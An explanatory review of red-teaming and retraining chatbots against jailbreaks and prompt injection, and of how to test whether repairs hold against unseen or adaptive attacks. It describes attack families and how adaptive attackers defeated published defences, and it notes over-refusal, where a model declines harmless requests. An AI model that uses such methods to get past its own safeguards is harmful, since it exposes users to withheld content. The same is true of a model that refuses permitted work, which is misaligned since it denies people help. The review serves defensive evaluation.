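# How well chatbot safety fixes generalize from known attacks to unseen ones

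## How chatbots are attacked and repaired

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary written language. Almost all current chatbots run on a language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Because that text includes insults, slurs and dangerous instructions, developers look for inputs that draw a harmful or offensive reply, called a failure, and then retrain the model on what they find. The search is called red-teaming, and the retraining is called a repair. A repair usually works against the attacks used in the retraining, but whether it also works against attacks that nobody tried is much less certain.

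Developers attack their own chatbots to find weaknesses before outsiders do. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Some users set out to corrupt it, partly through a function that made Tay repeat whatever they typed, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, reported that Tay sent racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized two days after the launch. Lee said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

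### The repair loop

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) introduced the procedure that later work has kept: build a system, let people break it, fix it by training on whatever broke it, and repeat. The system was a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, here safe and offensive messages. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would pass as safe. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) applied the procedure to the chatbot itself. Crowdworkers talked with a bot, tried to goad it into an unsafe reply, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe as they went.

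The loop starts with a search for inputs that make the chatbot misbehave, which people or a second language model can carry out. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 American crowdworkers to make models from the AI company Anthropic behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. At the laboratory DeepMind, Perez and colleagues had one model write half a million questions and put them all to a chatbot. Next, a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides which replies are harmful. Perez and colleagues used a classifier, which marked 18,444 replies (3.7%) as offensive. The developer then retrains the chatbot, which may lower the probability of the bad reply or teach the model a safe one to give instead. Finally, the developer tests the retrained model, and its remaining failures start the next round.

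Recent versions automate more of this. *ReSI* (2026) attacks the current model with several red-teaming methods, runs an automated search over training recipes using the attacks that succeeded, and targets the resulting model in the next round. It accepts an update only if the model keeps its existing safety behaviour and general abilities. This check matters because the easiest way to resist attacks is to refuse nearly everything. Any repair risks over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble attacks.

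### Retraining the model or guarding it

Most repairs use fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training a model after its main training, using a smaller set of chosen examples. These might be attacks paired with the replies the chatbot should have given. Perez and colleagues also suggest unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of the bad replies.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers for the chatbot to copy. The chatbot produces replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Ganguli and colleagues showed attackers two possible replies at each turn and asked them to pick the more harmful one, without defining "harmful". The researchers used these choices to train a preference model that scores more harmful replies lower, then trained the chatbot to get higher scores. This method is called reinforcement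 learning from human feedback. The preference model also scored helpfulness, because a chatbot could otherwise score well by giving harmless but useless replies.

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and add a classifier as a filter. Xu and colleagues ran theirs on both the user's messages and the bot's replies, and whenever it flagged one, the bot gave a stock answer or changed the subject. A developer may be able to repair such a system by retraining only the filter. But anyone who downloads an openly released model can remove the filter. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried "baked-in" safety, in which they used a classifier to find where training conversations turned unsafe, replaced the original replies there with safe ones, and trained the chatbot on the result.

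### Measuring failures

A filter can flag harmless messages or miss offensive ones, and it needs a score that reflects both errors. Take 1,000 messages, 100 of them offensive, and a filter that flags 90, of which 72 really are offensive. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that deserve the flag, is 72/90, or 80%. Its recall, the share of offensive messages that it flags, is 72%. The F1 score combines them:

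F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to about 76% here and stays low if either ingredient is low. Plain accuracy would mislead, since a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 900 of the 1,000 messages. An F1 score that averages over safe and offensive messages according to how common each is has the same trouble. On a set of Wikipedia comments, about a tenth of them offensive, Dinan and colleagues measured a simple classifier at 94.8% on the averaged score and at only 71.4% on F1 for the offensive class. They chose to work with the offensive-class figure.

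For the chatbot itself the usual measure is the attack success rate. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen a model's inputs, computes it as the number of jailbroken conversations divided by the number of all conversations. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed, 66 report such a rate. The division is easy. The trouble lies in what goes into it, starting with how many tries the attacker gets. If an attack has one chance in a hundred on any single try, the probability of at least one success in K tries is 1 − 0.99^K, and for K = 392 that is about 98%. The figure of 392 comes from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, who take apart a published contest in which one attack method had 392 sampled replies per request to succeed with and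 its rival had one. In a test of their own they put 160 requests, with no attack method applied, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. (Many of the requests were barely harmful to begin with, which is a further problem with the numbers in this field.)

The choice of judge affects the measured attack success rate just as much. Wan and colleagues gave identical replies to eight automated judges. On 520 replies from a Llama 3 model under one attack, one judge put the success rate at 1.9% and another at 7.7%, while the study's first author, labeling the replies by hand, put it at 5.0%. The 7.7% figure was high mostly because the judge flagged refusals, such as a reply that named a weapon while declining to help build one.

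Chouldechova and colleagues show what such errors do to a comparison. Let α be the true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts. The measured rate then comes out, on average, at

t·α + f·(1 − α)

so that two systems with the same α can get different scores if t and f differ between them. In their example both systems truly fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A repaired model is, for this purpose, a different system from the one before the repair. If retraining changes how the model words its refusals, the measured rate can move with no change in how often the model does harm.

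### Families of attack

An attack family is a group of attacks that come from the same method or share a style. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, has published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and most of the work on chatbots concerns a handful of families:

- Optimized character strings: an algorithm searches for a string, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes the model comply when it accompanies a request.
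- Rewriting by a second model: an attacking model rewords the request, gets a verdict on the reply from a judge, and tries again.
- Persuasion and role-play: the attacker argues for an answer, or gives the chatbot a character to play.
- Translation or encoding: the request arrives in a less common language or in a code that the model can read.
- Gradual steering: the conversation begins innocently and approaches the forbidden subject over several turns.

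These attacks do not all work for the same reason. According to the taxonomy, role-play makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. Translation and encoding work because the general training covered such inputs but the safety training did not, so the model understands the request and does not refuse it. A repair built on the first kind of attack might therefore do little against the second, but this would need to be tested.

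A jailbreak is an attack in which a user tries to get content that the chatbot should withhold. In a prompt injection, the hostile text is in material that the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the victim is often the user. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. NIST's terminology does little to clear up the confusion, since it calls the hostile web page "indirect prompt injection" and uses "direct prompt injection" for users who override the developer's instructions. The problems are different, though, because a request for a weapon is plainly harmful, while an injected instruction to forward an e-mail would be proper if it came from the user, so the model has to consider where the instruction came from.

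Companies' cycle of finding attacks and training against them is also now most visible in their work on prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that uses reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in a browsing agent, a model that views pages and clicks on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against this attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail" (quoted in ITPro). Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

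### The question in symbols

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let P be the probability distribution from which the training attacks come, and Q the distribution of the attacks that the model meets later. For an attack x and a reply y, let J(x, y) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The failure rate of a model M under Q is

R_Q(M) = Pr[J(x, y) = 1], where x comes from Q and y is M's reply to x

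and R_P(M) is the same thing with P in place of Q. A repair turns M into a new model M′. If the training has worked at all, R_P(M′) is lower than R_P(M). Nothing in that guarantees that R_Q(M′) is lower than R_Q(M). It may fall by as much, fall a little, stay put or even rise.

P depends heavily on who or what searched for the attacks. When Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make their attacking model more effective, the share of its questions that drew an offensive reply rose from 3.7% to over 40%, with the same chatbot and judge. But 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found one idea that worked (what would you do if nobody could see you?) and kept using it. When people write the attacks, a few of them can contribute most of the set. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced some 80%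 of the attacks. In self-play, where an attacking model and a defending model train against each other, P changes as training goes on.

A failure rate measured under P is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate under any other distribution. *CART* (2026), which presents an adaptive red-teaming system, cautions that its search deliberately concentrates on weak spots, so the failures it finds do not show how common failures are in ordinary use. Perez and colleagues likewise write that finding no failures is evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases", that is, under P.

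A result measured under P mathematically limits the result under Q only when the two distributions are close. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs, and R_P(M) and R_Q(M) can differ by at most this distance. The bound is useful for attacks that closely resemble the training attacks. But if P consists of role-play in English and Q of requests in cipher, the two have no inputs in common, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows a model that never fails under P to always fail under Q. Performance under Q then depends on what the model learned from the repair, which only a test with attacks from outside P can show. Testers can obtain such attacks by withholding a family from training, recruiting new attackers or running a new search.

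Q, the mix of attacks a chatbot faces, also changes over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attacks are role-play and succeed 40% of the time, while the other half are of other kinds and succeed 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is 35%. A repair that cuts role-play's success rate to 2% and leaves the rest untouched lowers the overall rate to 16%. If attackers then notice that role-play has stopped working and switch, so that nine in ten attacks use the other methods, the overall rate rises back above 27%, even though the repair still works as well against role-play as it did at first. NIST notes that evaluations capture a model's weaknesses at one moment and may understate what an attacker with more time, more resources or better luck could find.

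## How to test a repair on attacks it was not trained on

A held-out test measures a repaired model on attacks that the developer kept out of the retraining. How much it proves depends on how much those attacks differ from the training ones. They can range from new sentences found by the same search that supplied the training set to attacks by an outsider trying to break the repaired model.

### Splitting the attacks

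The easiest test is to split the known attacks at random, train on most of them and test on the rest. This estimates R_P(M′), the repaired model's failure rate on attacks drawn from P, the distribution that supplied the training attacks. A good score shows that the model did more than memorize particular prompts, but it can't show much else, because the test attacks came from the same search as the training attacks and share its biases.

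Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a random split can inflate a classifier's score. Fomin trained classifiers to recognize malicious prompts from a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it reads, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 with a random split, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. It therefore misranked 88 pairs in a thousand instead of 4. Across four models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Eleven of the datasets were wholly malicious or wholly harmless, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time, so a classifier could often have got the right answer by recognizing the source.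 Fomin does not conclude that this caused the gap, because removing the most suspicious features hardly changed the score.

A developer can also hold out harm topics, such as by training on role-play attacks about weapons and testing on role-play attacks about fraud. Success would show that the repair is not tied to one subject, but would not show whether it works on requests in cipher. Testing on only one topic can also mislead. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the Fable 5.1 release more than halved its predecessor's exposure on child safety under a tree search, in which an attacking model tries many branching rewordings. But the success rate of one-shot persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63% in the same release, which a test confined to child safety would have missed.

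Leaving out a whole attack family is a harder test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for a detector that protects the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to a chatbot. It leaves each of four attack families in turn out of both training and validation (the data for tuning a detector's settings), then tests the detector on that family and on harmless prompts. Keeping the family out of validation matters because a developer who picks the best of twenty versions by their scores on the "unseen" family has, in effect, trained on it. The detector caught 99.98% of the left-out attacks on average and raised no false alarms. However, all four families aimed to extract the system prompt, so the detector may have learned to recognize that goal. Attacks on a chatbot's safety training have many goals, so this result may not carry over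 to them.

Testers decide which attacks count as one family. A repair trained on meaningless character strings from one algorithm may face nothing really new in strings from another, even though the algorithms have different names. An average across attacks can also hide a weakness against one of them. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a defence on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and strings from one optimization algorithm, then tested it on nine attack types, six of them absent from training. Its headline rejection rate pools all nine, so judging how well the defence generalizes requires the separate rates for each attack. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the result for the worst attack type as well as the average, which revealed that a rival detector did reasonably well on some attacks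 but worse on others it had not been trained on.

Large benchmarks often leave users to separate the attacks used for training from those used for testing. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines 19 attack methods, 29 defences and 14 models with a shared corpus of 342 attack samples. The shared corpus makes scores comparable, but a defence trained on one of the 19 methods will also be tested on it unless the user removes that method.

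A developer can test a repair in a setting left out of training, for example by repairing a chatbot on conversations and then testing it as an agent, which reads tool results and acts on them. One of Fomin's datasets, InjecAgent, consists of 1,054 attacks planted in the results of tool calls. A classifier that had never trained on this dataset caught 98.9% of the attacks when it read Llama's activations. With a small Qwen model in Llama's place, the classifier caught none. Good transfer to a new setting on one model is therefore weak evidence of good transfer on another.

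### Families that earlier training already covered

A model may already have been trained on an attack family that was left out of the repair. Most chatbots go through safety training before anyone repairs them, and that training is most likely to have included the well-known jailbreaks.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested six models on 100 harmful requests, with and without various attacks. Persona attacks give the chatbot a fixed character that supposedly has no rules. On Vicuna, an old open model, three such attacks succeeded on 95% to 100% of the requests within five tries, compared with 58% for the same requests asked plainly. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the persona attacks succeeded on at most 1% of requests, lower than the rates for asking plainly (7% and 5%). Luo and Han think this is probably because of safety training against these personas.

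Suppose a developer repairs one of those newer models by training it on attacks written in cipher, then tests it on persona attacks as the unseen family. The model will pass almost perfectly, but it would have passed before the repair too. Running the unrepaired model on the same attacks would show this. That check could still miss a case where earlier training left a weak habit of refusing personas and the repair strengthened it by rewarding refusals of any kind. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, but they can reduce the problem by holding out attack families that appeared after the model did and that still work against it before the repair.

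### Why replayed attacks flatter a repair

A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, usually written against some other model. Collections of human jailbreaks are popular for this and include ideas that an automated search might never produce. Let Q₀ be the distribution of attacks that a search or a crowd finds against the old model M, and Q₁ the distribution that the same effort finds against the repaired model M′. A replay measures R_Q₀(M′), but R_Q₁(M′) is closer to what happens when people attack the released model.

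Chance alone can make R_Q₀(M′) look good. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports ten replies for each jailbreak prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the judge's scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Suppose each attack in a set works 30% of the time and was included because it worked once. The tester records the old model's failure rate as 100%, replays the set on the repaired model, gets 30%, and credits the repair with a 70-point improvement. The unrepaired model would have shown the same drop if retested. Selection can also distort the baseline score itself. The original classifier of Dinan and colleagues scored zero on messages that workers had collected because they fooled it.

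Attacks are also tailored to the model they target. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) had another language model write attacks against two small chatbots, Qwen and Llama, behind various defences. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen worked when replayed once on Llama behind the same defence. An attacker working directly on the defended Llama succeeded on 12% to 31% of the harmful requests, depending on the defence.

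In an adaptive test, the attacker runs a new search for attacks on the repaired model. The best-known example, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including retrained models, filters and protective instructions. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed and tuned it to that defence, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search or human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online contest, and the researchers checked successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just exploited flaws in the scoring. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues conclude that small static tests give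 a false sense of security, and that even a good adaptive test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Their attackers had generous computing power, and the aim was to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much harder it made the attacker's job. An attack success rate above 90% therefore doesn't show that a defence is useless. Showing that also requires the same attacker's success rate against the undefended model, which Bayoumi and colleagues report. Their defences don't change the model's weights, so they aren't repairs in the sense of retraining, but testing them poses the same problem. A self-reminder adds a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting marks the user's message as data, to keep the model from obeying instructions in it. The layered defence uses both and then has the model check its own reply. The table gives the percentage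 of 300 harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with up to ten adaptive tries.

| Defence | Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen 2.5 7B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

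Adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones in every condition, including with no defence. The static test therefore overstated how safe the defended model was, although on Qwen the layered defence still lowers the adaptive attack's success rate by 29 percentage points. The static test was more misleading on Llama, where the self-reminder and spotlighting scored about the same, but the adaptive attacker beat spotlighting nearly twice as often as the self-reminder.

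Learning from the model's replies may account for little of the rise in success with adaptive attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 requests to Qwen with the replies hidden, so that the attacker knew only that it had failed. It succeeded on 70 requests with no defence and 41 with the layered defence, compared with 72 and 48 when it could read the replies. Most of the gain came from having ten tries, so a fair comparison would give the replayed attacks ten tries as well. The attacker was a small model, Mistral 7B, and a stronger one might make better use of the replies.

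*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that static attacks on defended versions of Qwen3 4B succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. But the static average covers 420 cases and the adaptive average covers only a "vulnerable subset" of 40, so the choice of cases may explain part of the difference.

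### New people and new searches

An adaptive test can still repeat the kinds of attack used in training. If a developer trains against one search algorithm and then tests with the same algorithm, the attacks will be new but may share a style that the repair has learned to block. The test is much stronger if it uses a different search method or people who did not write any of the training attacks. Inviting the same crowd back could mean testing against the same few people's ideas, since a few workers can write most of a crowd's attacks, as in the study by Ganguli and colleagues.

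It is unclear whether human attackers or an automated search make the stronger final test. On a selected subset of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in their contest collectively succeeded every time. But that result compares hundreds of people with one algorithm in 2025, and attacking models have improved since. A few unmotivated volunteers would be a weak test, so a developer's report that people failed to break a repaired model means little unless it states how many people tried, how skilled they were, how long they had and what they knew about the repair.

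Later work has largely adopted the lesson of the 2025 study. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) requires every reported number to come from an attacker who knows the defence, and it identifies the one defence for which such an attack took too many resources. Fomin treats left-out datasets and adaptive attacks as complementary, since a classifier can transfer well to new data and still fail against someone trying to evade it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise calls for both held-out and adaptive attacks when a defence has been trained on attacks, because it can overfit to them. An adaptive attack can show that a defence has a weakness, while a left-out attack family shows how far the protection extends when nobody is searching for that weakness.

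### What to compare the repaired model with

Testers should also run the same attacks on the unrepaired model, with the same number of tries and the same judge. With Obidov and colleagues' defence, Llama 3.1 rejected 99.6% of attacks, but it already rejected 87.5% without it. On OpenChat 3.5, the same defence raised the rejection rate from 43.2% to 91.6%, a much larger improvement despite the lower final score. Some test sets leave little room for improvement. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped two popular benchmarks because their undefended models failed on only 0.7% and 2.2% of the prompts.

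A before-and-after comparison can't show that the training attacks caused the improvement, because retraining on almost any set of refusals may make a model more cautious. Testing this requires a control model with the same starting model, number of examples, training steps and target replies, so that only the attacks differ. In an invented example, a model fails on 40% of cipher attacks before training on role-play attacks and 25% afterward. If a control trained on the same number of plain harmful requests also ends at 25%, the role-play attacks added nothing against ciphers, and the improvement came from general practice in refusing. If the control ends at 38% instead, there is a good case that training on role-play attacks transferred to ciphers.

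A model that refuses too much can appear to generalize perfectly on any held-out attack test. As a baseline for their own method, Obidov and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 30 examples. The resulting model rejected 98.7% of attacks but accepted only 4.4% of ordinary harmless instructions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found a milder version of this problem in Fable 5, a commercial model. Much of its apparent robustness to adaptive search came from declining to engage.

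Ordinary harmless questions reveal only severe over-refusal, so testers also use harmless prompts that look like attacks. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 closely matched prompts that are harmful. In tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, the layered defence raised refusals of the safe prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, while refusals of the harmful ones rose by only 1.5 percentage points on each. Because XSTest is designed to provoke such mistakes, everyday users would meet fewer of them. A tester should also write harmless prompts in the style of the training attacks, such as an innocent role-play or a coded birthday greeting. If the repaired model refuses those, it has probably learned to refuse the style.

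The judge needs checking on both models. Solving Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the true failure rate α, with m as the measured rate, gives

α = (m − f) / (t − f)

where t is again the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts. A tester who estimates both from a hand-labelled sample can correct the score. If m is 24%, t is 80% and f is 10%, the true rate is about 20%. The tester has to estimate t and f separately for each model. If the judge guesses at random, t equals f and no correction is possible. That is a live concern, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit in which leading model judges did on average no better than chance on the unusual replies that attacks produce. The audit did not cover the further changes that a defence makes to a model's replies, which could make judging harder still.

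### How much a clean result proves

A repaired model that fails on none of 100 independent attacks could still have a true failure rate of nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the rate were 3%, the probability of seeing no failures would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. In general, n trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so a developer who wants to claim a rate below one in a thousand needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials have to be independent, because a hundred rewordings of ten attacks give the tester much less information than a hundred separate attacks.

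An attacker may also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts produce at least one success about 63% of the time. At 3% per attempt, the figure is 95%. A test of 100 single attempts with no successes doesn't rule out a 3% rate, so a model that passed it might still fail 95% of the time against an attacker with 100 tries.

These calculations are illustrations, and their assumption that every try has the same chance of success can be badly wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that such a calculation may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. In Luo and Han's figures, GPT-4o failed on 7% of plainly asked harmful requests within five tries. If every request had the same chance per try, that chance would be about 1.4%, and 80 tries should have succeeded on about 69% of the requests, but they succeeded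 on only 11%. A few requests were easy, and the rest hardly ever worked, however often the researchers repeated them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for these differences by drawing each request's chance of success from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A practical way to report a repair's results is to give the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries, since two models with the same rate on the first try can have very different rates by the hundredth.

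### Estimating the kinds of attack nobody has found

A failure rate doesn't show how many *kinds* of successful attack remain undiscovered. Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a forest and wonder how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The usual answer is the Good-Turing estimate, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. For n successful attacks, of which f₁ are each the only one of their kind,

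estimated probability that the next success is of a new kind = f₁ / n

Suppose a search finds 500 successful attacks, and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind. About 8% (40/500) of further successes from that search should then be of new kinds. The estimate works because each of those 40 attacks would have been new if it had come last, since none of the other 499 is of the same kind.

The 8% is a share of successful attacks, so if only one attack in twenty succeeds, about 0.4% of all further attacks will reveal a new kind. It doesn't measure how many kinds remain, which could be four common ones or thousands of rare ones. It also depends on how the tester sorts the attacks, because treating every role-play plot as its own kind produces many more one-offs than grouping them all under "role-play".

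*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to software testing, treating program inputs as the animals and program behaviours as the species. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI systems. Its method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. The paper tests the method on records of coding agents at work, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. Establishing with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Using an imperfect automatic judge with some human checking cut the human labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

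All this assumes that attacks are drawn independently from a distribution that stays fixed or changes in a way the tester knows. An attacker who adapts breaks that assumption. Suppose an automated search finds one trick that works and keeps using it, as the attacking model of Perez and colleagues did with invisibility. If 495 of 500 successes use that trick and the other 5 each use a trick seen only once, the estimate is that 1% of further successes will use a new trick. The developer then repairs the model against the common trick. Every later success must use a different one, and the 1% estimate can't predict how often it will be new.

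The Good-Turing estimate can be wrong even before a repair. Böhme's early experiments suggested that it worked reasonably well for a testing program that learns from its own results. Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for such programs, because the chance of hitting a given error grows as the program learns where to look. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. Li and colleagues call the stopping problem "hopeless" when the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one draw to the next. They can correct for sampling some tasks more than others, but only if the tester knows how the sample differs from real use, and nobody knows how it will differ from future attacks. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason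 to stop searching, though a high one is still a good reason to continue.

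## What repeated rounds of human attack and retraining show

A developer who cannot estimate how many kinds of attack remain can still have people attack each repaired version and see whether successful attacks become harder to find. Dinan and colleagues did this with a classifier in 2019. They tested every version on the attacks from every round, so their results show what each repair fixed and how much of that improvement carried over to later attacks.

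### Three rounds against a classifier

The starting classifier, A₀, was a version of BERT, a language model from Google, fine-tuned on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that A₀ would label safe. The instructions defined an offensive message as one that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two tries at each point. After collecting 1,000 messages that fooled A₀, the researchers trained a new version, A₁, on these and the Wikipedia comments, and workers then attacked A₁. Two more rounds of 1,000 messages each produced A₂ and A₃, both trained on all the data collected up to that point.

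As a control, the researchers trained another classifier, S₃, on 3,000 offensive messages that other workers wrote with no classifier to get past. S₃ and A₃ were trained on equal numbers of new offensive messages, but only A₃'s included messages written to get past a classifier. For testing, the researchers held out 100 offensive messages from each round and mixed them with 900 safe ones. The table gives the F1 score for the offensive class, out of 100.

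| Test messages | A₀ | S₃ | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Written with no classifier to beat | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0.0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0.0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |

The zeros result from how the test messages were selected. From the second round on, a message counted only if it got past both A₀ and the latest version, so the round 2 set contains nothing that A₀ or A₁ could catch, and the round 3 set contains nothing that A₀ or A₂ could catch. Because this selection fixed the starting score at 0, the rise to 59.9 on round 3 attacks does not measure a 60-point improvement. The 59.9 is also not a score on an unseen kind of attack, since A₃ had trained on 800 messages from the same round. A₃ still caught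 only 50 of the 100 offensive messages in the test.

A₁'s result on round 3 is a better measure of protection against later attacks. A₁ had trained on attacks from the first round only, and it caught 22 of the 100 messages and missed the other 78. S₃ caught 8, although it had trained on three times as many new offensive examples. Training on one round of attacks therefore helped the classifier catch attacks written two rounds later, and it helped much more than training on ordinary offensive messages.

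The later repairs didn't undo the earlier ones, though new kinds of attack may still have succeeded after each repair. On round 1 attacks, A₁ caught 70 of the 100 offensive messages, A₂ caught 81 and A₃ caught 86.

### How the attackers fared

The points that workers won are a better guide to resistance than most of the table, because the workers wrote new messages against the current version, making each round an adaptive test of the previous repair. Workers scored an average of 4.56 out of 5 against A₀, 2.56 against A₁ and 1.6 against A₂. The share of individual messages that got through fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then to 18.3%. Together, the two repairs cut the attackers' success per message by about three quarters, and the first contributed more than the second. Nobody attacked A₃ with single messages, so we don't know how well the third repair works against new attacks of that kind.

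Dinan and colleagues changed the format for the fourth round. Workers saw part of a friendly conversation and had to write an offensive reply that A₃ would pass as safe. The average score went back up to 2.89, although A₃ had been retrained more than any earlier version. A message that is harmless by itself can be cruel as a reply, and A₃ had trained only on isolated messages.

The repairs carried over to the conversational format, but weakly. In round 3, A₂ flagged 81% of the workers' messages. In round 4, the conversational round, A₃ flagged 22%, while A₀ flagged 5.5% of the same messages. The exact size of the setback is uncertain because the reported score for round 4 doesn't match the measured rate. In the first three rounds, the reported scores are almost exactly what two independent tries at the measured rate would give. In the fourth, 76.8% of messages got through, which should have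 given workers about 4.7 points, but the reported score was 2.89.

The researchers then trained classifiers on 2,400 of the conversational attacks. The best design, which received the earlier conversation marked off from the final line, reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 when it received only the final line. Some of the weakness therefore came from missing context, which more training examples could not have supplied.

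Workers also changed their language as the classifier improved. A word from a list of profanities appeared in 18.2% of ordinary messages, which were written with no classifier to beat, but in only 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round attacks. Across the same three sets, the share of messages containing the word "not" rose from 2.8% to 5.8% and then 9.8%. Annotators who compared 100 ordinary messages with 100 first-round attacks, without knowing which were which, found more figurative language in the attacks (19% against 11%) and more messages that required knowledge of the world (14% against 8%). Workers were moving towards implicit toxicity, in which the offence lies in the meaning of the message rather than in any single word. S₃'s F1 scores give an idea of how far they moved. The scores fell from 68.6 on the first round to 31.8 on the second and 13.7 on the third, even though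 nobody selected the attacks for fooling S₃.

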